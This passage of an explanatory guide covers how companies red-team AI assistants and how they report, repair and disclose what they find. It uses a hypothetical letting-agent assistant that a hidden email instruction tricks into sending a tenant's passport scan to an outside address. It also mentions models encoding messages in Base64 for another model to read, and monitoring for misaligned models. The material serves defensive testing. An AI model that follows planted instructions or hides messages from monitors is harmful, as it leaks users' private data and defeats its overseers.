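Hours are harder to compare than tries, because testers usually find the easy weaknesses early. Suppose the letting-agent company is choosing between two models, and its testers find six weaknesses in 200 hours with one and three in 50 hours with the other. They found weaknesses twice as fast in the second model, but they also spent less time on it, so it would be better to compare the first 50 hours on each. Half the team should also start with one model and half with the other, because what the testers learn from one will help them attack the other.

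### Rules for stopping

A company that decides when to stop testing by looking at the results can make a favorable result much more likely. Suppose testers have an even chance of breaking the assistant each week. If the company keeps testing until it gets a clean week, it has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of getting one within four weeks. Reporting only that week would make a weak product look strong. The company should set the stopping rules before the test starts and report the results from every week.

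AISI has published a tool that applies such a rule to automated tests. As Pilditch (2026) explains in *Knowing When to Stop*, the tool stops a test once the range that probably contains the true score is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide. In nine trial runs of about 2,000 attempts each, it would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. When the success rate seems to be below 1%, the tool treats the range as five times wider than it is, to avoid stopping just before a rare success.

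Pilditch's method requires that the order of attempts not matter, and Pilditch recommends shuffling them. The method suits benchmarks and measuring known attacks. When testers are looking for new attacks, their later attempts depend on what they learned from earlier ones, so a stopping rule based on effort makes more sense.

The letting-agent company could agree on these rules before the first week:

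- If the testers read another customer's email, they confirm it once and move on, since a single success is enough for the director to delay the release.
- When a hidden instruction works, they repeat it 100 times in fresh conversations and then stop measuring it.
- Each goal gets at least 150 hours unless the testers reach it sooner, however hopeless it seems.
- If the testers find a new kind of weakness in the fifth week, the company pays for two more weeks.

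A company will want to drop the last rule most, because it could delay the release on 1 March. But a new kind of weakness found so late in the test, unlike a new wording of an old attack, suggests that the testers were still learning and that more weaknesses remain. The company should set aside the money before the test starts, when nobody knows whether it will be needed.

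## Reporting, repairing and publishing the findings

In the sixth week, the letting-agent company's testers write a report on what they found. It has to work for the product director, who may read only the first page before deciding on the release, and for an engineer who has never met the testers but may have to repeat one of their attacks a year later.

### What a usable report contains

OpenAI asks its outside testers to record the exact prompts and answers, the category of the problem, a risk level and a note on how they chose that level, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds the time of the test, the steps for reproducing the flaw and the policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should also state how often it appears. The entry for the passport attack might look like this:

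| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An email gets the assistant to send a passport scan to an outside address |
| Evidence | The exact email, the assistant's log and the mail server's record, all in the encrypted folder |
| Version tested | Model version, standing instructions, tools and filters as of the second week |
| Conditions | The user asked only for a summary of new mail; 50 of 100 tries worked, each in a fresh conversation |
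| Access | The testers had read the standing instructions; an attacker needs only to send an email |
| Severity | High |
| Suggested repair | Ask the letting agent before sending any attachment |
| Not tested | Emails in other languages, the phone app |

Readers need the last row to tell attacks that failed from attacks that nobody tried. Testers will be tempted to leave it out because it makes their work look incomplete. The testers' repair is only a suggestion, since they know the attack better than they know the product.

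### From a finding to a permanent test

The company first triages the findings, sorting them by urgency and giving each one an owner and a deadline. Some findings are hard to sort because no rule covers them. For example, a prospective tenant might ask the assistant how low the landlord would go, and the assistant might reveal a figure from an old email when no rule told it not to. Ahmad and colleagues describe such cases as a key challenge after a test. OpenAI checks whether an existing policy covers each example, and if none does, it has to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

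After each repair, the same testers should attack the assistant again, and somebody should check that it still does its ordinary work. If a repair stops it sending tenancy agreements, customers will demand that the company undo the repair.

The attack can then become a permanent automated test. OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL-E 3, in which a language model rewrites each user's request before the generator draws anything. Open-ended red teaming had revealed weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the testers' prompts as examples and had it write many more. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable. The test was easy to repeat on later versions, but it examined only the rewritten requests, so it would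 have missed a forbidden picture that the generator drew from a harmless request.

Some findings raise new questions. Testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI then built evaluations to test whether one model could disguise a message and another could read it.

The letting-agent company could have a model write 200 variations of the passport email and withhold 50 of them from the engineers, who might otherwise tune the repair to the test. The company would run a sample every night and after any change to the model, instructions or tools. If an update brought the flaw back and the attack succeeded 10% of the time, 20 independent tries would have about an 88% chance of detecting it (1 − 0.9²⁰).

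A permanent test helps catch old flaws that return but is poor at finding new ones, as GPT-Red's successes against GPT-5.6 showed. Even if a product passes the test every night for a year, the company still needs people to attack it again.

### When no repair is complete

The company could block the wording of the testers' email, which would stop that email and perhaps a few like it. Or it could stop the assistant from sending attachments to addresses the letting agent has not approved. The assistant would still sometimes obey a stranger, but as long as the mail software enforced the rule, no wording would get the stranger a passport scan.

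Repairs outside the model matter so much because prompt injection may never be completely preventable, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as reported in ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025). An older attack, SQL injection, hides database commands in ordinary text, such as a name on a web form. Programmers can stop it by strictly separating data from instructions, but a language model doesn't reliably distinguish the two.

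The company will have to settle for a partial repair if letting agents need to send attachments to new addresses. Suppose the assistant asks for approval each time, and a busy letting agent wrongly approves one malicious reply in ten. An attack that used to work half the time would then work 5% of the time, but a thief who sends 20 emails would still have a 64% chance of getting a scan. If rejecting a reply also blocks its sender, the thief's chance falls to about 10% per email address, because a rejection is nine times as likely as an approval.

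The director should then accept the remaining risk by signing a short note that states the attack's remaining success rate, the reason for releasing the product anyway and a date for reviewing the decision. The company could tell customers, "We have made this attack much harder, and letting agents should check every attachment", which is accurate and gives them a precaution to take. It should avoid saying that it has "fixed" the flaw.

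### Warning other developers

When a company repairs a flaw, it protects only its own products. Google, for example, released models with the training-data weakness that OpenAI had already fixed in its own. Developers build language models in similar ways, so a flaw in one is a good reason to test the others. But people who find a flaw ordinarily report it only to the maker of the product they found it in, on the assumption that it affects no other product.

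Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

Jailbreaks are even harder to report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had a real channel for reporting them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Companies may stay silent because they fear lawsuits, since a record that they knew about a danger could later help someone prove negligence.

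Google has argued that disclosure programmes do not suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work by several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They seem to be right that a report is useful even when the repair is slow, since a developer can at least watch for the attack in the meantime.

Secrecy agreements make the problem worse. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks involving weapons forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, even after they are repaired, and OpenAI's secrecy agreement covers all findings. Testers who discover that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor. However, Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks that involve hacking requires no secrecy agreement and allows researchers to report the same jailbreak to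 other developers.

In September 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC considered in *From bugs to bypasses* how much of ordinary vulnerability disclosure could apply to safeguards. They proposed principles for programmes that invite reports of safeguard bypasses, some of which offer rewards. According to Professional Security, they drew on AISI's experience of judging Gray Swan's contest and on the NCSC's existing disclosure guide. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help keep safeguards effective after release. But a company needs sound basic security before it starts such a programme, or it may mishandle the reports. Sorting them also takes staff time.

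The fit is imperfect for other reasons too. Engineers may need dozens of tries to confirm a jailbreak. The report may also contain the model's dangerous answer, so a company needs somewhere safe to receive it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreaks, grade them, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Researchers could publish after a limited period. Computer security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI to the center. A collection of working jailbreaks for every major model would be worth stealing, but the clearing house could reduce this danger by deleting working attacks once developers have confirmed their repairs.

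Until such a body exists, a host can write into the contract that testers may warn other developers about a shared flaw after, say, 14 days. The warning should describe the weakness and how to test for it, but leave out any dangerous answers and stolen data.

### What outsiders should learn

The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends sharing as much as possible by default and adjusting the level of detail to the audience. The table shows how this advice applies to a test of safeguards.

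| | Public | Government institute or other trusted body | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method and limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version, settings and safeguards | Enough to interpret the result | In detail | In detail |
| Success rates, with margins of error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testers' conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working jailbreaks | No | Yes, by a secure route | Yes |
| Dangerous test questions | How the testers wrote and checked them, perhaps with invented samples | If it needs them, after vetting | If it needs them |

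The margins of error matter when comparing models. The institute gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. If someone repeated the test with similar questions, its score would probably fall between 74% and 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better.

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 asks for much the same information, with more about effort and errors. A report should give the number of attempts, the time and the computing cost, and explain how the testers drew out the model's best performance. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the report should call it a lower bound. The testers should also state how they checked for cheating, faulty tasks and questions the model had already seen. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a report that doesn't mention cheating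 is incomplete. OpenAI makes all these recommendations subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which would let a developer leave out almost anything.

Readers also need to know which users the tested safeguards apply to. Anthropic began using filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. A test of the public product during those 11 months could have been accurate without revealing this gap. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report.

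The letting-agent company could publish something like this without helping an attacker:

> We paid four outside testers a fixed fee to attack a copy of our assistant, and they spent about 640 hours on it. They were able to read another customer's email through a flaw that we have since repaired. They also got the assistant to send out a private attachment in 50 of 100 tries. The assistant now asks before sending any attachment, which makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. The testers confirmed both changes. They did not test the phone app or our search provider. We could correct factual errors in their report but could not change their conclusions.

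### How recent system cards compare

The strongest part of recent system cards is their description of the tested system. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 discloses which safeguard the smallest model lacks, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 states that a different model answers some requests. Readers need both details to interpret a jailbreak.

OpenAI also published how much compute it used in its own search for jailbreaks, along with AISI's unwelcome results, which comes close to what its playbook calls for.

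The results for GPT-6 Astra are better but harder to interpret. The outside testers found no serious jailbreak, though this depends partly on what OpenAI counted as one. OpenAI's account also doesn't mention AISI, so someone comparing the two models could easily conclude that AISI's attacks had stopped working, when AISI may not have repeated them on GPT-6 Astra.

A report that gives percentages also needs to give the number of attempts. In SecureBio's tests, Astra allowed about four percentage points fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference of that size could easily be chance with 100 requests per model, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

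A developer writes its own system card and decides which outside results to include, so even a detailed card is the developer's account of its own tests.

### What METR read and the public did not

A review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a public summary can leave out. The report assesses, among other things, whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals, a risk Anthropic called low. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one.

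In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

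Readers of the public version could therefore correctly conclude that the risk is low but misunderstand why, and so misjudge the risk from the next model. Good monitoring that keeps the risk low now may keep working on a somewhat more capable model, but if the risk is low because the models are limited, it could rise with every release.

METR's staff read only the one document for this review and did not attack anything. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The public still learned from the review that the missing material made the picture worse, which the redacted report could not show. Testers who cannot publish their evidence can often still disclose whether it raises or lowers concern.

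METR has since had much more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR listed in general terms what was missing.

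So the public got a more reliable account of what METR thought but could check little of it. This is still better than a veto, because readers know that evidence is missing and that METR stands by its conclusions.

Testers can also show how the host's comments changed their report. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report and published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Any test team could do the same with its summary, as long as both versions leave out the dangerous details.

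### Is red teaming "security theater"?

The best-known criticism of AI red teaming is that it mostly reassures people. Feffer and Sinha studied six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two early versions of Claude. The goals were often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowd workers with limited time sometimes kept returning to whichever subject they found easiest to succeed with. Examples of harmful answers became public in only half the cases. Organisers usually published what they paid crowd workers but not what they spent on experts.

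Feffer and Sinha mainly object that nobody defines what red teaming has to include or what happens when testers find something. They object less to the practice itself.

They acknowledge that they could not see the private work, because they relied on public reports and news stories. More of that work has become public since 2024. The American and British tests of 2025 led OpenAI and Anthropic to make substantial repairs, so those tests were not theatre.

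But the companies wrote most of the public accounts themselves and could choose which tests to describe. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the collaborations were voluntary. These examples show that red teaming can be serious, but they provide little evidence about how often it is. A real test can also reassure people too much, as the audit of Perplexity's Comet did.

One practical test for theatre is whether any result could have changed the host's plans. Feffer and Sinha's proposed questions include how much risk the host will accept and who is accountable for the repairs. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, likewise conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Most announcements leave these out, which is hard to excuse when critics and a leading developer both ask for them.

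### How much confidence an audit deserves

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an outside audit of an AI company. Red teaming is one part of such an audit. The costs are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors might conclude | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a system, some internal information | They found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden | $300,000–600,000 |
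| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, the right to examine anything | The company has done no large training runs in secret | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
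| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditors could conclude with high confidence that the safeguards are terrible. A company could advertise a high level without mentioning the result, so readers should ask for both.

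Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. METR's October review would not reach even AAL-1, because METR did not test a model. The November assessment seems closer to AAL-2 in depth, though it covered one question rather than all of the company's safety practices.

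The proposal's main weakness is that AAL-1 and AAL-2 largely depend on the company being honest, and the levels designed to catch a dishonest company don't exist yet. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if audits became normal. Neither point makes the scale less useful for describing what an audit did.

A small host cannot spend $300,000 on an audit, but it can copy two of the ideas. Its report can state what the type of test used could not have detected, and list the changes that would make the conclusions out of date, such as a new model version or a new tool.

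### Questions to ask about a red-teaming claim

A company that announces that its system "was red teamed" should be able to answer these questions without revealing a single attack:

1. Who attacked the system, who paid them, and could the company change or block their conclusions?
2. Which attacker did they imitate, and what was that attacker trying to achieve?
3. Which version did they attack, with which safeguards and tools, and do customers get the same one?
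4. What could the testers see or change that a real attacker could not?
5. How many hours and attempts did they make, and were they still finding new weaknesses at the end?
6. Who decided what counted as a success, and did they decide before the test?
7. Which attacks worked, and how often?
8. What has the company repaired, and did the same testers attack the repaired version?
9. What did nobody test?
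10. Did the company withhold anything that would make the result look worse?
11. What has changed in the system since the test?
12. What result would have delayed the release?
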